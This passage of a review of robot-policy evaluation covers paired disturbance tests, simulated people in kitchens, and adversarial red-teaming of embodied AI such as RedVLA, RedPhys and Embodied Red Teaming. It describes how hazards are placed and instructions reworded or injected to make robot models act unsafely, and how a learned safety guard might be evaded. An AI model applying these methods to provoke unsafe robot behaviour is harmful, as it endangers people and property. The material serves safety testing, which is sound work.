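| Fails undisturbed, succeeds disturbed | 0 | 6 |
| Fails in both runs | 8 | 2 |

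Robot A lost 3 of its 12 successes when the event occurred, and Robot B lost 9 of 12. This difference doesn't show in the averages because Robot B also gained six successes. The event may have helped in those six cases, perhaps by moving the cup somewhere easier to reach, or Robot B may be erratic. Running the undisturbed version twice would show how often Robot B's results change without the event.

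The pairs with different outcomes also show whether the fall could be due to chance. If the event made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Robot A's three losses and no gains would then be no more surprising than three coin tosses all landing on the same side, which happens one time in four. Six losses and no gains would be much stronger evidence, because a split that lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). This calculation is called McNemar's test, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to their results.

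These are the figures for five of the fourteen policies they tested:

| Policy | Undisturbed success | Disturbed success | Fall in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 13.4 | 20.8% |
| π0.5 | 79.7% | 65.7% | 13.9 | 21.6% |
| X-VLA | 62.6% | 37.7% | 24.9 | 43.3% |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1% | 39.4% | 25.7 | 42.3% |
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 11.0 | 56.1% |

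SmolVLA's success rate fell the least of all fourteen policies, but only because it had few successes to lose. With interference, it failed in more than half of the cases it had solved undisturbed. MolmoAct2's success rate fell slightly more, but it kept about four-fifths of its successes.

In a separate experiment, another policy, HiMem-WAM, succeeded in 72.5% of trials without a camera shift and 72.6% with one, but the outcome differed in 133 of 1,000 paired trials. With the shift, 66 successes became failures and 67 failures became successes, because of either the shift itself or chance variation after it.

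### Late reactions and unfamiliar views

Moving the target object caused the largest loss for 11 of the 14 policies. Slow reactions do not seem to explain the whole loss, although many policies plan several movements at once and carry them out before receiving a new image. When Zhang and colleagues varied how often four policies received new images, success remained at least 11 points lower with the event than without it at every setting. X-VLA even did better in disturbed runs when it received images less often.

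Changed conditions may be difficult even when they don't arrive mid-task. To check this for camera shifts, the team added a third kind of run, with the camera in its new position from the start. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of runs with the original view, 12.4% when the view changed midway and 1.3% when it was different throughout. Most of its trouble therefore came from the unfamiliar view rather than the interruption. A developer who saw only the first two figures might try to make the policy react faster when it needed training with more camera positions.

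Not all the undisturbed runs were easy, because many of the starting scenes, taken from two older robustness tests, already had unusual lighting, objects or camera angles. Automated checks screened out physically invalid scenes, but there was only an incomplete human review of whether every task was still possible after the event. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from tasks that no robot could have finished.

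### A simulated person in the kitchen

A person in a kitchen also takes up space and can get hurt. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, introduced a simulated benchmark called RoboHD to test this. It has 42 kitchen tasks for a wheeled robot with one arm. Each task has four scenes, one for each type of disturbance, making 168 in total:

| Type | What the person does | What the robot should do |
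|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Mops or sweeps in the robot's path | Wait or go round |
| Object state | Slides away a plate that the robot needs | Find the plate's new position |
| Task state | Closes the fridge that the robot has opened | Open it again or change the plan |
| Perceptual | Chops food beside the robot | Carry on and keep clear |

The person responds to the robot's progress, for example when it grasps an object or opens a door far enough. The robot succeeds only if it finishes the task without touching the person. Chen and colleagues tested four policies, first alone and then under their own control system, TRIP:

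| Policy | Alone, no person | Alone, with person | TRIP, no person | TRIP, with person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 10.1% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 6.5% |
| REKI-2B | 37.5% | 13.7% | 53.6% | 22.6% |
| PatchWAM | 39.9% | 18.5% | 56.5% | 24.4% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 61.9% | 20.8% | 73.2% | 38.7% |

Every policy working alone lost more than half of its success rate when the person was present. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 failed mainly by touching the person, which it did in 86 of 168 runs, about two-thirds of its failures. It did worst when the person moved an object, succeeding in 3 of 42 runs, compared with 14 of 42 when the person stood in its path. Moving the target was also the most damaging event for most policies in LIBERO-MAX.

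TRIP uses a general-purpose AI model to direct the policy. The model writes a small program, the tripwire, that checks the camera images while the policy moves the robot. If someone comes too close, the program stops the robot and the model decides what to do next. For comparison, the same model also directed the policy without tripwires, choosing how long each movement should last and checking the scene again afterwards. With Xiaomi-Robotics-1, this version succeeded in 31.0% of runs with the person, and the robot touched the person in 66 runs. TRIP reduced the number of runs with contact to 32.

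### Why success and contact need to count together

A robot can avoid touching anyone by standing still. Chen and colleagues tested a fixed rule that stopped the robot whenever the person was within 0.6 metres. With this rule, the robot avoided contact in 86.0% of the runs used for the safety score, compared with 81.3% for TRIP, but its success rate was only 16.1%, less than half of TRIP's. Ranking by contact alone would put the fixed rule first. Counting only completed tasks could instead favour a robot that pushed past the person to reach the fridge.

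For each policy, the safety score also excludes scenes that no method could solve even without the person, because a robot that got stuck in a corner would otherwise count as safe. The score treats all contact alike, whether the robot brushes a sleeve or hits someone in the face. The simulated person has no solid body and cannot be pushed, so the contact rate can't be converted into an injury rate.

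Simulation also gave TRIP more time to think. The simulated world paused while the AI models worked, whereas on a real robot TRIP's main model took 4.3 seconds on average to make a decision. Chen and colleagues therefore added a small physical test with a robot arm that had to hang up a mug or a towel. These are the combined results for the two tasks, with 20 runs in each cell:

| System | Undisturbed | Person blocks the arm | Person takes the object and returns it |
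|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone (π0.5) | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| AI model without tripwires | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| TRIP | 13 | 13 | 12 |

The tripwire checked the scene in about a quarter of a second, so TRIP could stop the arm long before the main model had decided what to do. The differences are too large to dismiss as chance. But the person in every run was one of the researchers, who probably knew which system was controlling the arm, and people can't repeat a hand movement exactly. Someone could therefore make one system look better by how they time an interruption, as the policies' builders did by how they placed the objects in RoboChallenge's experiment.

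### Help, hints and interruptions

People near a robot often aren't in its way. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) divides human activity into four conditions, including one in which the person does part of the robot's job. The benchmark has 37 simulated tabletop tasks. As in RoboHD, which several of the same developers worked on, any collision with the person makes the run a failure.

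Two hand-written controllers help to show what each condition demands. One knows where every object is and what the person is doing, and it succeeded in 99% of runs, which shows that the tasks are feasible. The other knows where the objects are but has no direct information about the person's actions. The table compares this second controller with π0, the best of the four trained policies overall:

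| Condition | Example | Controller without information about the person | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | Person offers a knife for the robot to put away | 38% | 16% |
| Contribution | Person puts one of two shoes in a box | 54% | 16% |
| Interruption | Person picks up the shoe that the robot needs | 0% | 9% |
| Co-presence | Person does unrelated work at the table | 97% | 31% |

The controller without information about the person worked well beside someone who was busy with something else, but almost never recovered when that person picked up an object the robot needed. To recover, the robot has to notice that the object is gone, wait for its return and pick it up from its new position, in addition to mapping the table accurately and grasping well.

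Averaged over all the tasks, π0 succeeded in 19% of runs, the imitation-learning policies ACT and Diffusion Policy in 10% and 9%, and SmolVLA in 6%. There are no equivalent figures for runs without a person, so these results do not show how much of the difficulty came from the person. Zhou and colleagues compared the two conditions only for ACT, in a separate experiment with matching tasks. Its success rate fell from 42% without a person to 10% with one. Training on demonstrations that included people raised the success rate with a person present to only 15%.

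Between 60% and 66% of the trained policies' failures were problems with handling objects or recovering after the person had changed something. Another 22% to 27% were collisions. The larger category combines ordinary fumbles with failures to resume after an interruption, so it doesn't show how many failures the person caused. Better task performance also didn't guarantee greater safety, since π0 succeeded most often but collided with the person in 20.7% of runs, about twice as often as ACT.

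A small physical test gave similar results. ACT, trained in simulation, controlled a real arm that had to put objects in a bin. It succeeded in 40% of 30 runs when working alone, 13% when a person did part of the job, and none when a person interrupted. Training on simulated demonstrations with people raised the success rate to 33% when a person did part of the job but did not help with interruptions.

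### Replaying a knock on a real arm

Physical tests are harder to repeat because nobody can restore a table and an arm to exactly the same state. In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem by recording the disturbance. To simulate a collision, their computer suddenly twisted all six joints of a real arm by random amounts. It stored those amounts and applied them again in the paired run.

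The pairs compared π0.5 alone with the same policy assisted by a recovery system called CoRe. When CoRe detects that something is wrong, it works out what the policy would have done from an earlier, normal position. It then moves the arm, and if necessary some of the objects, so that the policy can continue from there.

Random knocks vary in strength and direction, so without replay π0.5 might receive harder ones, which would make CoRe look better than it was. Replay also prevents a tester from unconsciously pushing one system more gently. The researchers ran the two trials in each pair back to back so that changes in the light or the camera's calibration would affect both about equally. The trials are still less closely matched than in LIBERO-MAX, because the arm may not be in exactly the same position when the knock comes.

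In a second physical test, the computer stopped the arm partway through the task and asked the operator to move all three objects on the table. The arm then continued. These are the results, with 20 runs per cell:

| Disturbance | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with CoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed knock to the arm | 9 | 17 |
| Operator moves all three objects | 4 | 19 |

Without disturbances, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 runs at picking, 19 of 20 at placing and all 20 at pushing. These runs were separate from the pairs, so the pairs measure the benefit of CoRe rather than the effect of the disturbances. The disturbances still clearly hurt performance, since π0.5 failed in most runs that included them.

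The operator's changes were less repeatable than the knocks. Both runs in a pair had the same objects in roughly the same layout, but a person can't put three objects in exactly the same places twice. The operator could also have made the rearrangement slightly easier for one system. The arm was stationary while the operator moved the objects, so the test did not show whether it would have avoided the operator's hands.

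Another problem is that CoRe recovers by putting back some of the objects the operator has moved, an average of 1.15 per recovery, and leaving the rest alone. That counts as a success in the test, but someone at home who has moved a bowl away from the edge of the table may not want the robot to put it back. HARP-Bench comes closer to testing for this, because its contribution tasks require the robot to accept what the person has done.

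### Scripted people and dangerous tests

The simulated people in RoboHD and HARP-Bench follow scripts, which makes the tests repeatable but leaves out much of what people do around robots. In RoboHD, someone blocking the robot's path steps aside once it comes within half a metre, and the robot always has room to get out of the way. In a real shopping centre, however, children repeatedly blocked a robot. A real person would also often pull a hand away from an approaching gripper, while a simulated one keeps chopping. The simulation could therefore overstate or understate how often contact would happen in a real kitchen.

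In the scripts, the person mops the floor, picks up a shoe or closes the fridge, but never tries to make the robot fail. The simulated person also doesn't learn from earlier runs. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 20.8% of RoboHD runs when working alone, averaged over the four types of disturbance, but in 7.1% when the person moved an object. An opponent who had noticed this weakness would move an object every time, so the lower figure would better indicate how well the robot could do against them. A more determined opponent could also try different moments and distances, much as the automated searches in adversarial testing do.

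Chen and colleagues reply that large physical tests with people aren't feasible because a robot could behave unexpectedly and hurt someone. Their results support this concern, since a policy that touches a simulated person in half of its runs should not be near a real one. In *Imagining Recovery*, 21 of the 100 runs of π0.5 on its own ended in a collision or an emergency stop, even though the operator moved objects only while the arm was stopped. That total also includes runs in which the instruction changed midway.

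The danger is a good reason to begin in simulation, but Zhou and colleagues warn that safety in simulation is not evidence of safe deployment. Some physical tests put nobody at risk, such as the German impact tests of the litter-picking robot. For a robot arm, testers could move a padded dummy hand into the workspace on a motorised rail and measure how hard the arm hits it. As with the recorded knocks, they could repeat the hand's movement exactly, at the same point in every run.

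## Searching for the conditions that make a robot fail: adversarial tests of embodied AI

An adversarial tester uses earlier runs to choose the next condition, unlike the scripted people in RoboHD and HARP-Bench. Suppose a glass could stand in any of 50 places on a kitchen table, and a robot clearing the table would knock it over in three of them. A tester who picks places at random will see the glass fall in about 6% of runs. A tester who finds one of the three bad places and leaves the glass there may see it fall every time. Both results are correct, but only the random test estimates how often glasses would fall in a home, and only if people put them down more or less at random.

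A search can also miss the problem. Ten different places picked at random would include none of the three bad ones about half the time. Learning from each run improves the odds, but a search that finds no failures is still weak evidence of safety, because a longer or better-designed one might have found some.

### What the adversary wants, knows and may change

In a threat model, the adversary's aim could be to make the robot drop a plate or pick up a knife. The adversary could know anything from how the robot moves to the parameters of its policy, and might be allowed to change the positions of objects but not the robot's software. A full threat model also limits how many attempts the adversary gets.

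*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also records where an adversary first gets into the system. A robot might turn the wrong way because it correctly reads a misleading sign and treats it as a command, or because a bright light corrupts its camera image. A better camera might help with the light but not with the sign, so the developers need to know which one the tester used.

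Three projects used very different threat models. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) varied the wording of instructions. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved hazardous objects around a simulated scene. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) altered images and questions given to AI models that interpret physical scenes.

| | Embodied Red Teaming | RedVLA | RedPhys |
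|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | The robot fails its task | The robot does a particular unsafe thing | The model gives a wrong answer |
| Knowledge | A camera image, the task and which instructions failed | How the robot moved in earlier runs | The image, question and correct answer |
| Permitted changes | The wording of the instruction | Usually the position of one added object | The image or the text, depending on the method |
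| Budget | Up to three rounds of refinement | Up to ten search steps | One attempt on the tested model |

None of the three adversaries has access to the internals of the model under test. Other researchers test whether a robot still refuses harmful requests when someone uses prompts to try to bypass its safeguards.

The difference in aims matters because a robot can fail harmlessly or do damage while completing its task.

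### RedVLA: a knife on the rim of the bowl

RedVLA's scenes come from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The testers keep the instruction the same and, in most scenes, add a single object, such as a knife, a wine bottle or a book. In others, the hazard is something already in the scene, such as a plate they have moved out of reach.

The search has a human stage and an automatic one. An annotator places the object where the arm tends to pass or close its gripper, then adjusts the object's position until a trial policy causes the unsafe event. A reviewer checks that the task is still possible. A program then runs the policy under test, compares the gripper's path with the object's position, and shifts the object slightly before the next run. The program rejects positions in which objects overlap or the scene collapses, and it stops when the unsafe event occurs or after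 ten steps.

The simulator classifies behaviour as unsafe using coded rules about contact, force and the order of events. Some rules cover a single event, such as grasping a knife. Others cover repeated events, such as knocking a bowl several times, or a sequence, such as turning on the stove and putting a book on it. The rules make the results consistent, but one rule covers any collision with a wine bottle, so a light touch may count the same as knocking it over.

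Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs on 135 scenes. These are the results for the models with the lowest and highest overall rates, with equal weight for each category of hazard:

| Type of rule | Scenes | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single event | 99 | 94.9% | 96.6% |
| Repeated event | 22 | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| Sequence of events | 14 | 26.2% | 93.7% |
| Overall | 135 | 64.9% | 95.5% |

The other four models had overall rates of 90% to 93%. Without the added hazards, π0 behaved unsafely in 0.5% of runs, compared with 93.2% in the search.

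Most of these failures happened while the robot was working on its assigned task. On average across the six models, the robot completed the task but broke the safety rule in 50% of trials. In another 35%, it broke the rule and handled at least one of the right objects but did not finish the task. In fewer than 3%, it broke the rule without touching anything relevant to the task. An evaluation based on success rates alone would therefore have counted more than half of the unsafe trials as successes.

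### Are better robots less safe?

Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to push into unsafe behaviour. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed more of the ordinary tasks than the original (97.1% compared with 76.5%) but also had a higher rate of unsafe behaviour (90.5% compared with 64.9%).

Much of this pattern comes from the 14 scenes with sequence rules. To put a book on a hot stove, a robot has to turn on the stove, pick up the book and place it accurately. OpenVLA may have been too clumsy to get that far. The sequence scenes fall into four of the ten hazard categories, so they make up 40% of the overall score but only about 10% of the scenes. If each scene counted equally, OpenVLA's rate would be about 87% and π0.5's about 96%, shrinking the gap from 31 points to 10.

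Improving a clumsy robot's grip without teaching it about hazards could make it more dangerous, so a developer would need to repeat the safety tests after each improvement.

### Was the task still possible?

A fair safety test has to leave the robot a safe way to do the job. RedVLA's annotators checked that a collision-free path existed in theory, and included a scene only when all of them agreed. HARP-Bench offers stronger evidence of feasibility, because its hand-written controller completed the tasks.

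RedVLA's results give some reason for doubt. In one category of three scenes, none of the six models ever completed the task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models going for the hazardous object instead of the correct one. That may be right, but in their worked example, the robot has to put a coffee pot on the stove, and the annotator replaced the pot with a black book. If the pot was no longer in the scene, no robot could have completed the task. The unsafe result would still be meaningful, since a careful robot would leave the book alone, but the low success rate would not.

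### A guard trained on the failures

Zhang and colleagues also used the unsafe runs to train a guard for π0. The guard monitors the policy's internal signals and stops the robot when they resemble those from earlier unsafe runs. Half of the safe runs in its training data also contained a hazardous object, so the guard could not succeed just by learning to recognise knives and bottles.

| | Familiar tasks | Two unfamiliar tasks |
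|---|---|---|
| Unsafe without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Unsafe with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success on ordinary tasks | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The guard prevented more than half of the unsafe outcomes even on unfamiliar tasks, but the robot still did something unsafe in nearly half of those scenes, so it is not ready for use in a kitchen. The results also do not include a new search aimed at the guarded robot. An adversary who knew about the guard could look for hazards it misses, so the remaining risk could be higher against such an adversary.

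### RedPhys: a plausible wrong answer for every scene

RedVLA's testers had to specify each unsafe event and choose an object that could cause it. In RedPhys, an AI model chooses the objective. For each of 832 cases, it examines the image, the question and the correct answer, then proposes a wrong answer that would be plausible in that scene. If a gripper is moving right, for instance, the objective might be to make the model being tested answer that it is moving left. A second model produces an image that would fit the wrong answer, and the first model checks the image and returns it for changes if necessary.

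The advantage is that researchers can compare different attack methods on the same mistake. If they used one method to make a model confuse left with right and another to make it miss a lorry, a difference in success might only show that one mistake was easier to cause.

Lou and colleagues compared 12 methods on 13 models. The cases covered driving, grasping, household activities and other physical situations, but no robot moved. The models only answered questions about images. These are the average error rates for several conditions:

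| Condition | Wrong answers | Increase over no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 32.9% | – |
| Local image changes meant to be physically plausible | 33.0% | 0.1 points |
| Simple blend with the misleading image | 44.8% | 11.9 points |
| Most effective subtle change to the image | 54.6% | 21.7 points |
| Misleading instructions added to the question | 64.8% | 31.9 points |

Lou and colleagues count any wrong answer as a successful attack, including those the model would have given without the attack. A reported attack success rate of 33.0% therefore amounts to almost no effect. Reporting the share of successes lost, as LIBERO-MAX does, would be more informative.

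Larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. Among three versions of the model Qwen3.5, the largest answered 72.8% of the unaltered questions correctly and the smallest 68.9%. When misleading instructions were added, these two versions had almost the same error rate, at 64.3% and 63.7%. To add such instructions, an attacker must be able to edit the question, and a passer-by usually can't do that to someone else's robot.

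### The same job in different words

Embodied Red Teaming was an early attempt to find a robot's weaknesses automatically. In 2024, Karnik and colleagues noticed that a robot could follow "Open the drawer" but fail when told to grip the handle gently and pull it. They gave GPT-4o an image of the scene and a short task description, and asked it to write challenging instructions for the task. They tested the robot on these instructions in simulation, then gave GPT-4o the ones the robot had failed to carry out as examples for the next round.

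The team tested a policy called 3D-Diffuser on two sets of simulated tasks. On CALVIN, its success rate fell from 90% with the original instructions to 53% with the generated ones. On RLBench, it fell from 79% to 3%. Many of the instructions generated for CALVIN also made a second policy, GR-1, fail, although the search had used only 3D-Diffuser's failures. This suggests that the two policies share a weakness.

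The larger drop, on RLBench, took the least searching, because GPT-4o's first instructions were already so difficult that the team used them without any feedback from the robot. The 3% therefore mainly reflects how poorly this policy handled unfamiliar wording. The team suspected this was because RLBench's original instructions came from templates and gave the policy little variety to learn from.

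Some rewordings may also have changed the task. One original instruction was to slide a pink block to the left, but the generated version was to move it to the left side of the table. A robot could follow the original by sliding the block a few centimetres and still fail the generated version. A person would have to check each instruction to tell whether a robot failed because it misunderstood or because the rewording had changed the task.

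### RoboPRO: a fixed list instead of a search

Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) also changed wording, images and objects in *RoboPRO*, but they did not use the robot's failures to choose the next condition. Their benchmark has 80 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot in an office, a study and two kitchens. They tested three policies with 13 kinds of perturbation, such as blurred images, unfamiliar furniture textures and instructions containing irrelevant background information.

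On a subset of 12 tasks, the perturbations reduced each policy's success rate by only about 2 percentage points on average, because their effects partly offset each other. Changes in wording lowered success by 6 to 8 points, while visual changes raised it by 3 or 4, probably partly by chance. An adversary limited to this list could therefore lower success by more than the average suggests.

Clutter had a larger effect. In the cluttered scenes, the simulator placed 6 to 15 obstacles at random in the space the arms would sweep through during a successful run. The obstacles were therefore likely to get in the way, but the simulator did not keep moving them until the robot hit one.

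| Policy | Success, uncluttered | Success, cluttered | Success without unsafe contact, cluttered | Runs with unsafe contact, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 48% | 32% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 33% | 45% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 28% | 39% |

RoboPRO counts contact as unsafe only if an object the robot was not supposed to move shifts by more than a centimetre or turns by about 6 degrees, or if the robot keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

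π0.5 was both the most successful policy and the one with the fewest unsafe contacts in clutter, whereas in RedVLA it had the highest rate of unsafe behaviour. The search may explain part of the difference, because RedVLA's program moved the hazard to suit each policy's own path. A robot with smooth, predictable movements could be good at avoiding obstacles in general and still be easy to set a trap for. Training may matter too. Li and colleagues had trained all three policies on demonstrations that included avoiding clutter, and a version of π0.5 trained only on uncluttered scenes succeeded less than half as often in clutter as the other versions.

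The two benchmarks also used different tasks, robots and definitions of harm, so comparing their totals cannot isolate the effect of searching. A tester could isolate it by keeping the hazards, policies and rules the same and changing only how the positions are chosen. RedVLA includes a partial test of this kind with π0, in which RedVLA's placements caused more unsafe behaviour than random ones.

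### Would the failures happen on a real robot?

A simulated gripper may slide under a knife that a real one would push away. The search makes this problem worse because it may find a position that works only through a flaw in the simulator's physics.

Zhang and colleagues addressed the objection with a small trial on real Franka arms controlled by the models π0 and π0.5. The arms had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time when no hazards were present. The researchers then put a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path. The robots picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. Each task had only ten trials, so nine unsafe runs would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

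The trial is good evidence that these policies can make the same kinds of mistake on real hardware. It does not show that the positions found in simulation would also cause mistakes there, because the researchers do not describe searching for positions on the real arms or transferring any from the simulator. They could test this by rebuilding a sample of the simulated scenes on a real table, with a blunt knife, and comparing the positions from the search with random ones.

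### Would anyone meet these conditions?

An unrestricted adversary can produce conditions that nobody would encounter. According to Liu and colleagues, a physical attack has to work within limits set by viewing angle, distance, lighting, motion and objects that block the view. A printed pattern that works when the camera faces it directly may fail when the robot approaches from the side.

The RedPhys results support this objection, since the method restricted to plausible local changes had almost no effect on average. But this was only one method, tested with one attempt and without query access to the models. A different plausible change might have worked.

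RedVLA's hazards are easier to defend because people do leave knives across bowls and bottles near plates, and the robot sees them through an unaltered camera. The program checks that the objects could physically rest where it puts them, but not how often people leave them there. A rare arrangement can still matter if it leads to a fire, but if the damage is minor, a developer would want to know how common the arrangement is before spending months on a fix.

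### How much depends on the number of attempts?

RedVLA's headline rates appear to count a trial as unsafe if the robot broke the rule at any step of the search. Each step is another run, so the robot has several chances to break the rule even if moving the object makes no difference.

Zhang and colleagues reran π0.5 in the scenes that the search had found for it, and it behaved unsafely in 59.3% of single runs, far below the headline 95.5%. Choosing scenes because they have just produced a failure favours chance failures, which may explain some of the gap. The rate was already 57.0% in the scenes as the annotators had left them, before the automatic search, so the search made little difference to how often this policy behaved unsafely in a single run.

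In 82.6% of the annotators' original scenes, π0 behaved unsafely at least once in five runs, so much of the headline 93.2% could come from repeated runs rather than from the search. The search was more useful with other models. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's rate of unsafe behavior in single runs rose from 46.9% in the original scenes to 70.5% in the scenes the search found for it.

Results that depend on the budget are still informative. A failure that appears in the first run is more worrying than one that takes a thousand runs to find. Zhang and colleagues report how the rate rises with the number of steps, with most of the increase in the first six. The budget should also include human effort. At three to five minutes per scene, the annotators would have spent about 7 to 11 hours on the 135 scenes before the automatic search began.

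### Harm that nobody may test

RedVLA's four hazard categories are damage to objects, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot, and harm to the surroundings, such as fire. None of them is injury to a person. A robot that carries a knife across a table with no one nearby is acting unsafely, but this doesn't show whether it would stop if a child reached for a plate.

Testers can't use a child to answer that question. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that systematically testing situations in which a robot may hurt someone is neither ethical nor legal. They consider simulators only a partial substitute, because they represent human behaviour and real physics poorly. Rare accidents are especially hard to simulate, since they often result from several small problems with sensing, movement and contact occurring at once.

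Testers can still measure part of the risk with a blunt knife and a padded dummy, as they could in interference tests. If the robot never hits the dummy hard, that is only weak evidence that it is safe, because its policy may react differently to a person who flinches or grabs the robot's arm.

The survey recommends more detailed digital copies of real settings, automated searches for rare failures, and mathematical checks of movements the robot has never carried out. It also calls for rules that would allow realistic physical stress tests while limiting the risk. To avoid dangerous runs, *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) instead uses a program that detects unusual conditions to predict which ones will make a policy fail. Developers could use these predictions to decide what to test first with the dummy, but they would still need physical runs to check the predictions.

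## What carries over from open competitions to adversarial testing

Testers who want to search for failures in physical robots need scenes they can rebuild, impartial judges, a record of human help and a rule for stopping dangerous runs. Competition organisers have provided all of these, but mostly at events where no opponent controlled what the robots faced or tried to make them fail. The robot fights in Beijing are among the few exceptions. Testers therefore have to infer, for the most part, how well the organisers' methods would work against an adversary.

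In the table's last column, "tested" means that researchers have published results from adversarial tests that worked this way, almost all of them run on images or in simulators. "Inferred" means that the judgement is based only on how the contests worked.

| Design element | What it secures in a contest | Does it survive an adversary? | What has to change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged scene with known answers | Judges can mark each run | Yes, if the task stays the same | The adversary may change only the surroundings | Tested |
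| Hidden or random conditions | Teams can't rehearse the exact run | Partly, since chance rarely finds the worst case | Someone chooses the conditions and hides the choice from the team | Tested |
| Logged interventions | Separates the robot's work from people's | Yes | The log also covers the adversary's actions | Inferred |
| Human baseline | Shows that the task is possible | Yes, but not as a comparison of skill | Use it to check that the altered task is still possible | Inferred |
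| Blind paired runs | Evaluators can't favour a robot | Not during the search | Search openly, then confirm blind | Inferred |
| Partial credit | Separates robots that all fail | Partly, since it can reward harmful progress | Score harm separately and measure near misses | Tested |
| Independent judges | No team marks itself | Yes | Judges also check what the adversary changed | Tested |
| Safety stops | Prevents damage and injury | Partly, since an adversary can provoke them | Set the rule in advance and count stops separately | Inferred |

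### Keeping the task fixed

DARPA's organisers could score a robot's report because they had chosen every wound beforehand. An adversary who can change the task undermines this kind of scoring, as when a book replaced the coffee pot in one RedVLA scene. *OpenART* (2026), a framework for testing software agents, keeps the goal and the scoring the same in every round and lets the adversary change only permitted parts of the agent's surroundings. An increase in failures in later rounds therefore cannot be due to a harder task or stricter scoring.

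On a triage course, the adversary could move a smoke machine or park a truck beside a casualty, but could not add a wound. These changes might still hide a wound so well that no robot could photograph it. If a person steering the same robot can find the wound, the task is still possible.

The human baseline is less useful for comparing skill. If an adversary spends a week looking for streets where a rover's program fails, a person will probably drive much better on those streets, partly because nobody searched for streets where the person fails. A fair comparison would need to spend as long looking for the person's failures as for the program's.

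### Random pushes and deliberate ones

RedVLA (Zhang and colleagues) calls most existing safety benchmarks passive because they use fixed environments and do not probe for weaknesses. Randomising the conditions makes a test harder to rehearse, but the robot may still never meet the condition it handles worst.

*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on real hardware in which a controller had to swing a double pendulum upright and keep it there while the motors pushed it at random moments. Each of the four finalists had ten trials. The organisers had also calculated a robustness score in simulation, based on success under six kinds of disturbance, including delays, noisy measurements and random pushes.

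In one of the contest's two tracks, the controller with the lowest simulated robustness score, 0.24 out of 1, won with ten successes in ten trials. The controller with the highest score, 0.75, succeeded once. In the other track, the controller with the highest simulated score won.

The winner of the first track had learned from recordings of the real pendulum, which probably explains much of the reversal. Its developers had also trained it on simulated pushes like those in the contest. They knew how the organisers would generate the pushes, but not when they would come. An adversary could wait until the pendulum was almost upright and push it in whichever direction the controller corrected most slowly. The best two controllers usually recovered when someone hit the pendulum with a stick, so they had some robustness beyond the pushes they had trained for. Wiebe and colleagues do not report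 how many times this was tried.

### Searching openly and confirming blind

RoboArena hides the names of policies so that evaluators can't easily favour one. An adversary can't work blind, because searching for failures depends on watching how a particular robot fails. But a second group could confirm the failure blind. They would rebuild the scene that caused it, along with an ordinary version, and run the robot in both without knowing which one the adversary had chosen. This would stop them from, for example, placing a knife slightly closer to the arm to get the result they expected.

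To compare two robots fairly, an adversary has to search for difficult scenes against both. Suppose it searches only against robot P and finds 20 scenes. P fails in 16 of them and robot Q in only 6. Q is not necessarily safer, because the adversary chose the scenes to suit P's weaknesses. If the adversary then spent the same effort searching against Q and found another 20 scenes, both robots would have to run in all 40.

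The log of interventions has to cover both the operators and the adversary. DARPA recorded how long operators had their hands on the controllers. An adversarial test would also need to record, on the same clock, every object the adversary moved and every person who approached the robot. Otherwise, readers may be unable to tell whether someone who touched the robot was helping or attacking it. Judges would need the same record to check that the adversary followed the rules.

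### Harmful progress, near misses and stops

Progress scores can reward dangerous behaviour. A robot that carries a knife to the wrong place may earn points for finding, grasping and lifting it, while a robot that stops when it sees the knife earns none. Testers therefore need to score harm separately, so that progress on the task can't offset it.

Testers can also apply the idea of partial credit to failure, by measuring how close a robot came to it. In the UAV Testing Competition, teams write programs that place obstacles in the path of a simulated drone. According to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), a flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. If moving an obstacle reduces the drone's closest approach from 4 metres to 2, the flight is still safe, but the tester has learned which way to move the obstacle next.

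Whether a safety stop counts as a failure depends on the adversary's aim. A robot that stops by itself has resisted an attack meant to injure someone, but not one meant to block deliveries. When an operator presses the stop button, nobody finds out whether harm would have followed. RoboColosseum counts these operator stops as failures, but in adversarial testing that rule would count as a success any attack that frightens a nervous operator into stopping the robot. Someone independent of both sides should apply a written rule for stopping, and the results should list operators' stops separately from the robot's own.

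### Four ways to score remote control

Four open competitions treated remotely controlled robots differently from autonomous ones. The Robot Warrior Challenge put remotely controlled robots in separate classes. The Beijing half marathon penalized them by multiplying their times by 1.2, and euROBIN did so by multiplying their points by a factor below 1. RoboCup@Home banned remote control.

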